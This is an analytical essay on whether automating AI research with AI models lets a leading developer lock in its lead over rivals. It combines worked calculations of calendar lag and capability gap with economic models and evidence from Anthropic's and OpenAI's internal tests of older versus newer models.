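# How rival AI developers can automate their own research with previously released models

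## The claim that automation locks in a lead, and the objection that rivals can automate too

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that improves AI systems, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most capable models already do this on a large scale, mostly with their own models. The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, released or not, and every other developer is a follower. Some people in the field expect automation to turn a small lead into a lasting one, because the leader has the best automated researchers. Others answer that followers can automate too, using models that are already released. Much of the dispute is about how much less a developer would gain from automating with a model that is six months or a year old than with the best one.

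### How developers build a frontier model, and what AI now does

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models, is a huge set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a developer tunes on text and then on practice tasks such as repairing a program. Most of the work comes before the big training run, in finding out what to put into it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how a single improvement gets into a model: researchers design it, write tests to judge whether the model gets better, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, watch the training for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge it into the run for a core model. A failure at any step can hold up everything else.

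Most improvements in AI research are small, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, describes the daily work as a grinding search for them in model architecture, training data and tooling. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimates that these gains add up to about fourfold a year for a single lab, meaning that the same computing power produces a model four times better than it would without them.

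Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides it into four levels, from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and then coming up with ideas for them, to directing a whole research programme at the top.

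AI does much of the less demanding work in AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by its human research staff. An agent is a model run inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop so that it can run code, read the result and try again. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

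People still make the high-level decisions in AI research. OpenAI classified its agents' output using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Its staff set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic likewise reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

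A research speed-up is how many times faster a developer makes progress with AI help than without it, and none of these figures measures that. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was about four times as much output as without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Greater output also doesn't mean equally faster progress, because human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the pace of the whole.

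### The compounding claim

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that a lead in AI can last. It ranks computing power above every other input. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, which make each chip more productive. On this view, a rival short of chips cannot make up for the shortage with better methods, because finding those methods also takes chips. The effect grows stronger once frontier models start to do the research and each helps to build its successor. In Anthropic's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", which then becomes a durable lead.

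The argument gets stronger as more research is automated, because a rival can hire good human researchers but needs chips to run automated ones. *When AI builds itself* describes an end point where AI systems design their own successors and the pace of development depends only on the supply of computing power. A leader with more chips would then have more and better researchers than its rivals, and more machines for their experiments.

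In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American labs led Chinese labs by several months or more, and thought that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It said this would require tighter American export controls on chips and an end to Chinese labs' use of American models, including as tools for their own research. With the second condition, Anthropic in effect concedes that automation can also help rivals who have access to the best model, since otherwise their access would hardly matter.

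It is also not settled that research compounds at all. Some participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe could imagine AI's boost to research growing from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. Others expected a plateau or persistent bottlenecks. Hyperdimensional suggests that with ten times as many researchers, the fourfold yearly gain might become fortyfold, eightfold or only 4.8-fold. At 4.8-fold, a race would look much as it does today, and if there were a plateau, followers would eventually catch up.

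### Two ways to measure a lead

"Lead" can mean either a calendar lag or a capability gap. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader's model was as capable as the follower's is now. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's model is than the follower's at the same moment.

One measure of a model's capability is the length of software task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks a year later. A follower that reached Sonnet 3.7's level only in March 2026 would be twelve months behind Anthropic, and its model would manage tasks one-eighth as long as those Opus 4.6 could complete.

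How a lag in months translates into a gap in task length depends on the speed of progress. If task length doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months amounts to a gap of 2^(*L*/*d*) times. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. A twelve-month lag meant a gap of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times, at the old pace and means 2^(12/4), or 8 times, at the new one. So when progress speeds up, the gap in task length can grow much larger even if a follower stays the same number of months behind.

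That matters most to people who worry about a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one that would let its holder overpower every rival and keep them from recovering. Anthropic cites its own Claude Mythos Preview as a warning. The model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic expects a state to be able to field a new capability like this "in weeks, not years", in which case a lead of even a few months leaves time to exploit it. For the advantage to be decisive, the lead must also be large enough for the leader to disable the rival, and the leader must act before the rival catches up. Anthropic does not claim that a lead would become decisive in this way. It rejects the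 idea of a race with a finish line and describes the contest as ongoing.

### The symmetry objection and the replies to it

The symmetry objection is that automated research speeds up followers as well as the leader, so it need not widen the lead. Suppose GPT-6 trains GPT-7 and GPT-7 trains GPT-8, where the names stand for any successive models from one company. Once GPT-8 is on sale, a fast follower can use it to build GPT-9. The follower didn't pay to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8, so it has spent far less than OpenAI, and it may now be ahead.

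The idea that the follower comes out ahead is the weakest part of the objection, because it ignores the release delay, which is the time between the leader's first internal use of a capability and the day a follower can use an equal one. Researchers often start using a new model before the public gets it, as Toner and colleagues found, so OpenAI would be well into developing GPT-9 on the day the follower could first buy GPT-8. The follower loses little if the delay is a few weeks, but if it is a year, the follower always does its research with models a year behind the leader's.

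The story also leaves out know-how. A follower that pays to use GPT-8 does not learn how OpenAI made it. Even with GPT-8's help, the follower has to rediscover much of what went into GPT-7 and GPT-8 before it can go beyond them, and it needs the chips for a training run of that size. These gaps weaken the objection, but it is still a serious problem for the compounding claim, because the leader loses its monopoly on its best automated researchers on the day it sells them.

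The obvious reply is that the leader need not sell them. It could keep its best model for internal use and release weaker general models, or strong but narrow ones, or only products that the model has made. It could also ration. If automated research takes thousands of copies working at once, a cap on how much any customer may run would leave outsiders with too few. Or it could sell to everyone except rivals, and bar them by contract, by law or by technical means. (None of this helps if somebody steals the weights.)

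Toner and colleagues propose that companies disclose the gap between their internal and released models, because a company that gains a competitive edge from automated research may hold its best model back for longer. Holding a model back means giving up sales that could pay for the company's chips.

Anthropic tried to block rivals in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. In the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, it announced limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (quoted in Willison, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, 2026). The examples were pipelines for the first stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and chip design. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude. At first users could not see when the limits applied. After two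 days of complaints the company made them visible but kept them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own model development with Anthropic's latest model. The same article describes a grey market in which proxies resell Claude to Chinese developers for as little as a tenth of the list price. Proxies hide who is making a request, but the new filters can still examine what it is about, though perhaps not reliably.

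*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces a passage of the system card in which Anthropic says it is worried about the overall pace of AI development. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard drew the opposite conclusion from the same worry, in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. Howard argued that to slow the frontier, the company with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should be free to do so. He said Anthropic had done the reverse, which both advances the frontier and increases the imbalance of power. Howard is right about the imbalance. But the symmetry objection also applies to his proposal, which would not hold the frontier still because followers with free use of the top model could use it to build a better one.

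### Three routes to automation

How much a leader can do about a follower automating its research depends on whether the follower downloads an open-weight model, rents a commercial one, or uses its own.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A follower can use the model for research and also build its next model from the weights, so that the next model starts out as capable as the downloaded one. Nobody can monitor or limit the follower's use of the model, or take it back, and Anthropic points out that users can remove whatever safeguards the maker built in. The follower does need its own chips, and it may get little of the training data or information about how the model was trained. It also depends on someone choosing to release the weights, and Anthropic notes that Chinese labs, which often release capable open-weight models, seem to be moving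 towards keeping their best ones to themselves.

Customers use a commercial model through a paid service without receiving its parameters, so a follower that rents one gets only the work it does. For example, the follower can send in a broken training script and get back a working one. This help may be better than any downloadable model could give, and because the rented model runs on the provider's machines, the follower's own chips stay free for experiments. But the follower's own model doesn't improve until the help produces results. The follower can try to copy some of the rented model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the rented model's outputs. Providers forbid this, and Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing it on a large scale.

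The provider of a rented model can refuse requests, slow them down or pass them to a weaker model. Governments can also restrict access. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. It restored access on July 1, after the government had lifted the controls. A lab that had built its research around either model would have suddenly lost access to it for almost three weeks.

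A follower's own model is safe from all of that, and the follower can use it on confidential code without showing anything to a competitor. The follower also knows the model well. Toner and colleagues observe that developers are good at choosing tasks that suit their own models, and that they tend to train and test those models on AI research because that is the work they are doing. But a follower's model is by definition weaker than the leader's, so each hour of automated work is likely to produce less. How much less depends on the task. In one trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6.

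## A worked calculation of a leader and a follower who both automate

A follower with a weaker model does research more slowly, so its next model comes later, which slows its research again. Simple arithmetic can partly show whether these delays add up to an ever-growing lead. The calculation below applies the same rule for research speed to a leader and a follower and varies which models the follower uses. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows the true rule and the numbers are round.

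### A rule for research speed

Let *a* be the capability of a developer's best model, measured in years of progress at the pace of human researchers without AI. Unaided researchers would need three years to get from the starting point to a model at *a* = 3. A capability gap of 2 means the follower is two years of unaided work behind the leader.

Suppose research speed equals 1 + *m*, where *m* is the capability of the model that the researchers use. At the starting point, *m* is 0 and research moves at the human pace, one year of progress per calendar year. Research is twice as fast with a model at *m* = 1 and five times as fast with a model at *m* = 4.

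The leader always uses its own newest model, so its capability *a* grows at a rate of 1 + *a*. This gives *a* = e^*t* − 1, where *t* is the number of calendar years since the start and e is about 2.718. The leader has made 1.7 years of progress after one year and 6.4 after two.

The calculation leaves out a good deal that would slow the leader and the follower alike. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the same loop, a better AI model takes time to make research faster, some of the benefit is lost along the way, and further improvement gets harder. Real models also arrive in steps, because training each generation can take months, as Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

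### A follower that uses its own models, or the leader's

The follower reaches the starting point six months after the leader. If it does its research with its own models, its capability is e^(*t* − 0.5) − 1. After two years its capability is 3.5, which the leader reached at eighteen months. The gap has grown from 0.65 to 2.9 years of progress, but the calendar lag stays at six months.

With any formula that makes speed depend on capability in the same way for both developers, the follower repeats the leader's path six months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, came to this conclusion in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he withdrew part of an argument he had made in 2019. He had argued that in a period of fast progress a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and that a leader had a reasonable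 chance of keeping it for a few years. He wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. If all projects hoard their ideas, the leader's hoard grows fastest, but the others stay the same number of months behind. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart, so that the distance between them grows while the time gap stays at three seconds.

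If the follower can rent the leader's models three months after the leader starts to use them, its speed always equals the leader's speed three months earlier, and its capability is e^(*t* − 0.25) − e^0.25. After two years its capability is 4.5, which the leader reached 3.6 months earlier. The capability gap is then 1.9 and still growing, but the time lag keeps shrinking towards the three-month release delay. This is because the follower's own model stays 0.28 years of progress behind the one it rents, and that much progress takes less time as research gets faster.

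This follower never catches up with the leader, or even with the model it rents. In the strongest version of the symmetry objection, a company buys access to GPT-8 and uses it to overtake OpenAI. Under the rule used here, the company could do that only if it had some other advantage, such as more chips. With a three-month delay, it would have to get at least 28% more research than OpenAI out of the same model.

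In his review, Kokotajlo supposes that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries open to everyone, as if a strong wind pushed both cars. The first car's lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time. A rented model that both developers can use acts like that wind. With no release delay, the gap would stay at 0.65 years, and after two years the lag would be down to about a month.

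If the leader instead delays release by 12 months, the follower could rent a model at 1.7 after two years, but its own model is already at 3.5. It therefore uses its own, and the lag stays at six months with a gap of 2.9, as if the leader had released nothing. A leader's models help a follower's research only when the release delay is shorter than the follower's calendar lag.

### A follower that is short of other inputs

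So far the calculation has assumed that the follower is as productive as the leader would be with the same model. Real followers may have fewer chips, less data or fewer good researchers, so suppose instead that the follower works at half that speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical study of a possible pause in AI development, assumes that four times the computing power doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a follower with a quarter of the leader's research chips would work at half the leader's speed when both use the same model.

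If this follower uses its own models, it is 15 months behind after two years and falls another six months behind every year, without limit. The lead grows in time as well as in capability, which is what people usually mean by a lead that compounds. It grows in time because the follower is short of other inputs. A follower with equally weak models but other inputs equal to the leader's kept its six-month lag.

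If the half-speed follower can use the leader's models after three months, it is about 10 months behind after two years, and its lag never exceeds about 11 months. Under this rule the leader's speed doubles every 8.3 months, so working at half speed adds 8.3 months to that limit, and the release delay adds another three.

| The follower's situation | Calendar lag after two years | Capability gap after two years | Calendar lag in the long run |
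|---|---|---|---|
| Own models | 6 months | 2.9 years of progress | 6 months |
| Leader's models after 3 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 | 3 months |
| Leader's models available after 12 months, so it uses its own | 6 months | 2.9 | 6 months |
| Half speed, own models | 15 months | 5.3 | Grows without limit |
| Half speed, leader's models after 3 months | 10 months | 4.2 | About 11 months |

Access to the leader's models helps the weakest followers most. After two years, it saves the follower with equal inputs 2.4 months and the half-speed follower about five. Even access to year-old models would eventually help the half-speed follower. After eighteen months, its lag on its own models passes a year, so the leader's year-old models become better than its own, and using them would permanently keep its lag below about 20 months. A leader that wanted its lead over such a rival to keep growing would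 have to withhold its old models as well as its new ones.

### When speed jumps at a threshold

Research speed might not rise smoothly with capability, because AI could be of little use until it can do the whole job and then become very useful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that progress will speed up dramatically once AI can do most or all of AI research. On this view, whoever crosses that threshold first, even by a little, can "leverage it into an unsurmountable advantage".

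To test that, suppose research runs at speed 1 below some level of capability and at speed 10 above it. The leader is six months ahead when it crosses that level. The follower, using its own models, needs another six months at speed 1 to reach it. In that time the leader, at speed 10, makes five years of progress, so its lead grows from half a year of progress to five years.

The calendar lag is still six months. Once the follower has automated its research, it also moves at speed 10, and the gap in progress stays at five years instead of compounding. The advantage is insurmountable in the sense that the follower can't close this gap while both run at the same speed. But whatever the leader can do today, the follower will be able to do in six months, and if progress has a ceiling, the follower will reach it six months after the leader.

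Being first therefore matters most if the leader can use a five-year lead within those six months to stop the follower from crossing, or to take something it can keep. A state might disable its rival's data centres, for instance. If the leader only does more research, the follower ends up six months behind, as it was before.

Selling access to the model also weakens the leader's advantage. If the leader rents out its first model above the threshold after three months, the follower speeds up while its own models are still below the threshold. The gap then settles at 2.75 years and the lag at 3.3 months. The leader benefits by far the most from holding a model back during the first three months after it crosses the threshold.

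Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that AI able to replace every researcher at an AI company would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power. The estimate assumes 30 AI systems per human researcher, each as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast. It rests largely on surveys of a few researchers and on guesswork, as Forethought says, but a jump to 10 is well inside its range.

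A threshold would also make evidence hard to interpret. Under this rule, a newer model speeds up research no more than an older one does while both are below the threshold. Tests at that stage would show that followers lose nothing by using old models, with no sign of the jump to come.

### Whether a fast leader can escape copying

None of these cases includes leaks, spying or reverse engineering, which followers have often used to catch up in other technologies. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, a co-author of both Forethought studies, disagree about whether these methods would still work once AI had made the leader's research much faster.

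Kokotajlo argues that copying happens at a human pace. If one country's progress ran at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still take the usual months or years to reverse-engineer its new products, which would be out of date by then. He also expects fewer leaks, because humans would no longer hold the important secrets and a company can prevent leaks by its AI systems more easily than leaks by an industry full of people. Hacking into a more advanced rival would also be harder.

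Davidson replies that if AI makes designing something new 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because the copier starts with clues. He also thinks that spies and hackers account for only a small part of technology's spread, and that more of it comes from companies selling and publishing their work.

Davidson was assuming a follower with AI about as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming one with only human engineers. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if both sides had equally good AI, but he expects the follower's AI to be much worse. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's research is running 100 times faster. Davidson granted that copying could well be too slow in such a scenario.

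How far the lag shrinks depends on whether copying speeds up along with the follower's own research. Suppose the follower uses its own models, and copying adds a fixed quarter of a year of progress every calendar year, which is the human pace Kokotajlo describes. The lag still falls from six months to 3.9 months after two years, and tends to 3.3 months. If copying instead speeds up with the follower's research, as Davidson expects, so that it always adds a quarter to the follower's speed, the lag is 1.5 months after two years, and the follower catches up half a year later.

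Human-pace copying helps the follower this much because it begins early, when the leader is slow too. Each copied idea improves the follower's model, and the better model speeds up all its later research. If the same copying begins only after two years, when the leader is moving at more than seven times the human pace, the lag never falls below 5.3 months. So Kokotajlo is right that a leader already moving fast has little to fear from human copying, but ideas that leak before then can shrink its lead much more.

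The threshold case makes early secrets even more valuable. When the leader crosses the threshold, the follower is half a year of progress short of it, and the leader already has the ideas the follower lacks. Human researchers may have found many of those ideas, and they can leak them. If copying then lets the follower cover that half-year at twice the human pace, it crosses after three months, and the leader is 2.5 years ahead instead of five. Kokotajlo's point that copied technology will be out of date matters less here, because a follower six months behind can still use an idea that is two months old when it arrives.

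Davidson also asks who would sell AI to the follower. Competing American companies might let German firms use their AI for almost anything, including copying American technology. A single company that had developed the technology itself would have good reason to refuse. In the calculation, the first case corresponds to a short release delay and the second to a very long one.

### Two larger models

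*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models the same kind of contest between two economies over 20 years. It assumes that AI can replace human labour in any task. The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology, how widely it uses AI, its hardware and, in one version, its capital, which together determine the gap in income.

Each advantage can strengthen the others. Better technology encourages wider use, and wider use generates experience that improves the technology. Higher income pays for the additional hardware that wider use requires. But technology also spreads to the follower, and leads in use and hardware tend to fade.

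Once the initial head start is over, the technology gap *x* changes at the rate λ*x* + β*z*, where *z* is the gap in the use of AI and β is the strength of learning from use. The most important term is λ*x*, which depends on technology alone. If λ is negative, the gap tends to close by itself; at λ = −0.14, it would halve in about five years. If λ is positive, better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster than the follower can catch up, so the gap tends to widen by itself.

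A gap can also grow when λ is negative. While hardware is plentiful, this happens if learning from use and the tendency of better technology to widen use are together strong enough. Specifically, βρ must exceed the product of λ and the corresponding term for use, where ρ measures how strongly better technology widens use. When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead pull away by spending its higher income on more hardware.

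Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and λ was positive in 96% of those. The gap grew in the remaining runs too, but on average the leader was only about 30% richer at the end. A longer head start hardly changed how often the economies diverged, but it made extreme outcomes more common. Where capital adjusted quickly, 46% of runs reached the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a 24-month one.

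These percentages depend on the range chosen for λ. The simulation drew λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so λ was positive in about five out of eight runs, and any positive value is enough for divergence in this model. The percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not offer them as forecasts.

The top of that range matters for the symmetry objection because Sytsma calculates it by assuming that only the leader automates AI research. Automation is assumed to make the leader's software progress four times as fast, a figure within Forethought's range. Software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. In the model, half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology, and a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma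 rounds down to 0.5.

If the follower automates too, only the difference between the two speed-ups should count. With a fourfold speed-up for the leader and a threefold one for the follower, the factor (4 − 1) becomes (4 − 3), and λ is a third as large. With equal speed-ups, this source of divergence disappears. Sytsma's most extreme runs therefore assume that the symmetry objection fails.

A second difference is that Sytsma's model measures gaps and does not include a calendar lag. In the worked calculation, the gap between the leader and a follower that uses its own models also grows exponentially. That would count as divergence under Sytsma's test, even though the follower is never more than six months behind. Whether such a follower has lost depends on what the leader can do with the gap.

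The model suggests that it is hard for a follower to respond effectively once it is far behind. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own, with measures that slowed the leader's technological progress and hardware growth. The strongest version of these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs where λ had been negative, but in only 12% of those where it had been positive.

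Gan's model is closer to the worked calculation because it concerns AI developers and measures time in months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for the spread of the leader's knowledge, which closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. Gan also measures a lead by catch-up time, or how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops advancing. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap closes because less is left to copy. The follower must close the last of the gap through its own research, which runs at only 13% of the leader's pace when the two are equally capable. With the leader's computing power, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from judgements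 by the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they would require, so the 81% is not a measurement.

Suppose the follower uses its own models and also closes a share δ of the gap per year, following Gan's rule for diffusion. The gap then grows at the rate 1 − δ, so it widens if δ is below 1 and shrinks if δ is above 1. Gan's figure of 10.6% a month comes to about 1.3 a year, enough to cut the lag to about three weeks after two years. At half that rate the gap would grow, though the lag would still fall to about two months. The gap therefore shrinks only if ideas spread faster than automation builds on them. Sytsma's λ expresses the same balance in a single number.

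### What the evidence has to supply

How steeply research speed rises with model quality is the hardest thing to know. Suppose each year of progress adds *k* to research speed. With *k* = 1, the value used so far, a follower using models six months behind the leader's works at 61% of the leader's speed. If *k* is 0.5, it eventually works at 78%, and if *k* is 2, at only 37%. For the same six-month lag, the gap after two years would be 1.2 years of progress if *k* is 0.5 and 17 years if *k* is 2. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's rough reading, six months makes a hundredfold difference in speed.

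Progress may follow a gentler slope. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one. Adding automated researchers therefore speeds up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks. Forethought uses a number, *r*, to compare the extra research that better software makes possible with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. After the jump from full automation, progress keeps accelerating only if *r* is above 1. Forethought puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates at first. If *r* were exactly 1, speed would jump and then hold steady, as in the threshold case.

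Giving the same research task to people or agents with older and newer models would provide direct evidence on steepness. METR compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 in this way, but on only one task.

The release delay is easier to observe. If a follower relies on the leader's models, each extra month of delay eventually adds a month to the lag, until the follower's own models become the better choice. The relevant delay is the time until rivals can use a model for AI research, so a model counts as unreleased if the company sells it but refuses requests to help build a competitor.

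The follower's other inputs, such as computing power, determine whether its lag stops growing when it uses its own models, and how large the lag becomes when it uses the leader's. With a release delay of *D* years, a follower that works at a fraction *f* of the leader's speed with the same model ends up *D* + ln(1/*f*)/*k* years behind. Estimates of *f* vary considerably even for computing power alone. Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40%, while Gan's assumption implies a 68% slowdown. If *k* = 1 and the leader releases its models after three months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would end up about nine months behind on the researchers' estimate and about 17 months behind on Gan's assumption.

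## What older models could do in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own research tests

No lab has published how fast its research would go with last year's model, so how much an older model would slow research has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have published narrower comparisons of successive models, or of successive months, on parts of the work. Both companies are describing their own products, but the comparisons are still useful because the older models are similar to what a follower has to work with. The loss from using an older model varies greatly between kinds of work.

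### Making training code run faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. The goal and the measure of success are fixed, so the model only has to rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

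The score therefore rose about 17-fold in eleven months. If it had risen at a steady rate, a model six months older than Mythos Preview would have made the code about 11 times as fast. This is only a rough estimate, because real scores rise in steps with each new model. On this task, a follower using an eleven-month-old model would have done slightly worse than a good engineer with a day to work on it, and a follower using a six-month-old model would have done much better than the engineer.

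Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a gain in real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have usually already tuned the code for a large training run, so there is less to gain. The company puts more weight on the comparison between models, which all start from the same code.

Even that comparison can exaggerate the disadvantage of using the older model. If the starting code takes an hour to run, Opus 4 cuts that to 20 minutes (67% less) and Mythos Preview cuts it to 69 seconds (98% less). A researcher waiting for a single result therefore gets most of the benefit from the older model. But a lab that is short of chips can do 17 runs with the newer model's code for every one with the older model's, so a follower with few chips has the most to lose from using the older model. It can make up the loss if someone publishes the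 faster code, because the code runs equally fast whichever model the follower uses.

### Open-ended problems and the choice of the next step

The loss looks larger on problems nobody has clearly specified. Anthropic sorts the jobs its staff give to Claude Code, its coding agent, into four levels of difficulty. The hardest are open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days.

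Claude's success rate on such problems rose by 50 percentage points in six months, from about 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026. A session succeeds if a Claude model, acting as judge, finds that the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. Staff would therefore have had to step in on about 74 of every 100 problems with the November models, compared with 24 with the May models. A lab with the older models would need roughly three times as much human attention for the same work.

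That is a large disadvantage, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the one on training code. The problems were whatever staff brought, so they varied from month to month, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can cause short-term swings. The judge was also from the same model family as the agent.

Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour, all from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on an open-ended question. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the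 time for Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.5's 51% doesn't mean it matched researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose every suggestion that didn't win was worse than the researcher's choice. A lab that always followed Mythos Preview's suggestions would then improve its decisions overall only if its researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of them. With Opus 4.5, they would have to go wrong in 97%. No competent lab's researchers go wrong that often, so in April 2026 people still had to choose the direction, whichever model they used. Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.5 was mainly that it gave better suggestions when a researcher had already gone wrong.

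The test has other limits. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge compared a step whose results it could see with an untested one. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Agents can do much more of the research themselves when their results can be scored. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose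 the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Any model that could do this work in April is at least eight months old by December, so a developer six months behind Anthropic should be able to run similar projects by then.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers actually give them, and it updated these estimates in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human help succeeded at an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, which suggests that an older model's relative disadvantage grows as tasks get longer.

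OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in the models. Researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them more, which would hide some of the improvement, or more suitable work as they learn what agents are good at, which would exaggerate it. Changes to the harness may also have contributed to the gain. A follower could copy those changes without having a better model, so it might do better than 23% by putting March's model into October's harness.

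The kind of task affected success rates more than seven months of progress did. From August 1 to October 18, the success rate was 79% on checks of training runs and 25% on inference code, a gap of 54 points. The rate on the shorter tasks rose by 23 points from March to October.

An older model that fails on its own may still be useful with human help. In the six months before its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A follower whose staff have the time can get more out of a weaker agent by steering it more.

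### Where an older model costs most

A rival that uses older models loses the most on tasks that the newest models have only just learned. It loses little on tasks that older models already do well or that the newest models still do badly. For example, OpenAI's agents fail three times out of four on inference code, so using an older model can't lower the success rate by more than 25 percentage points.

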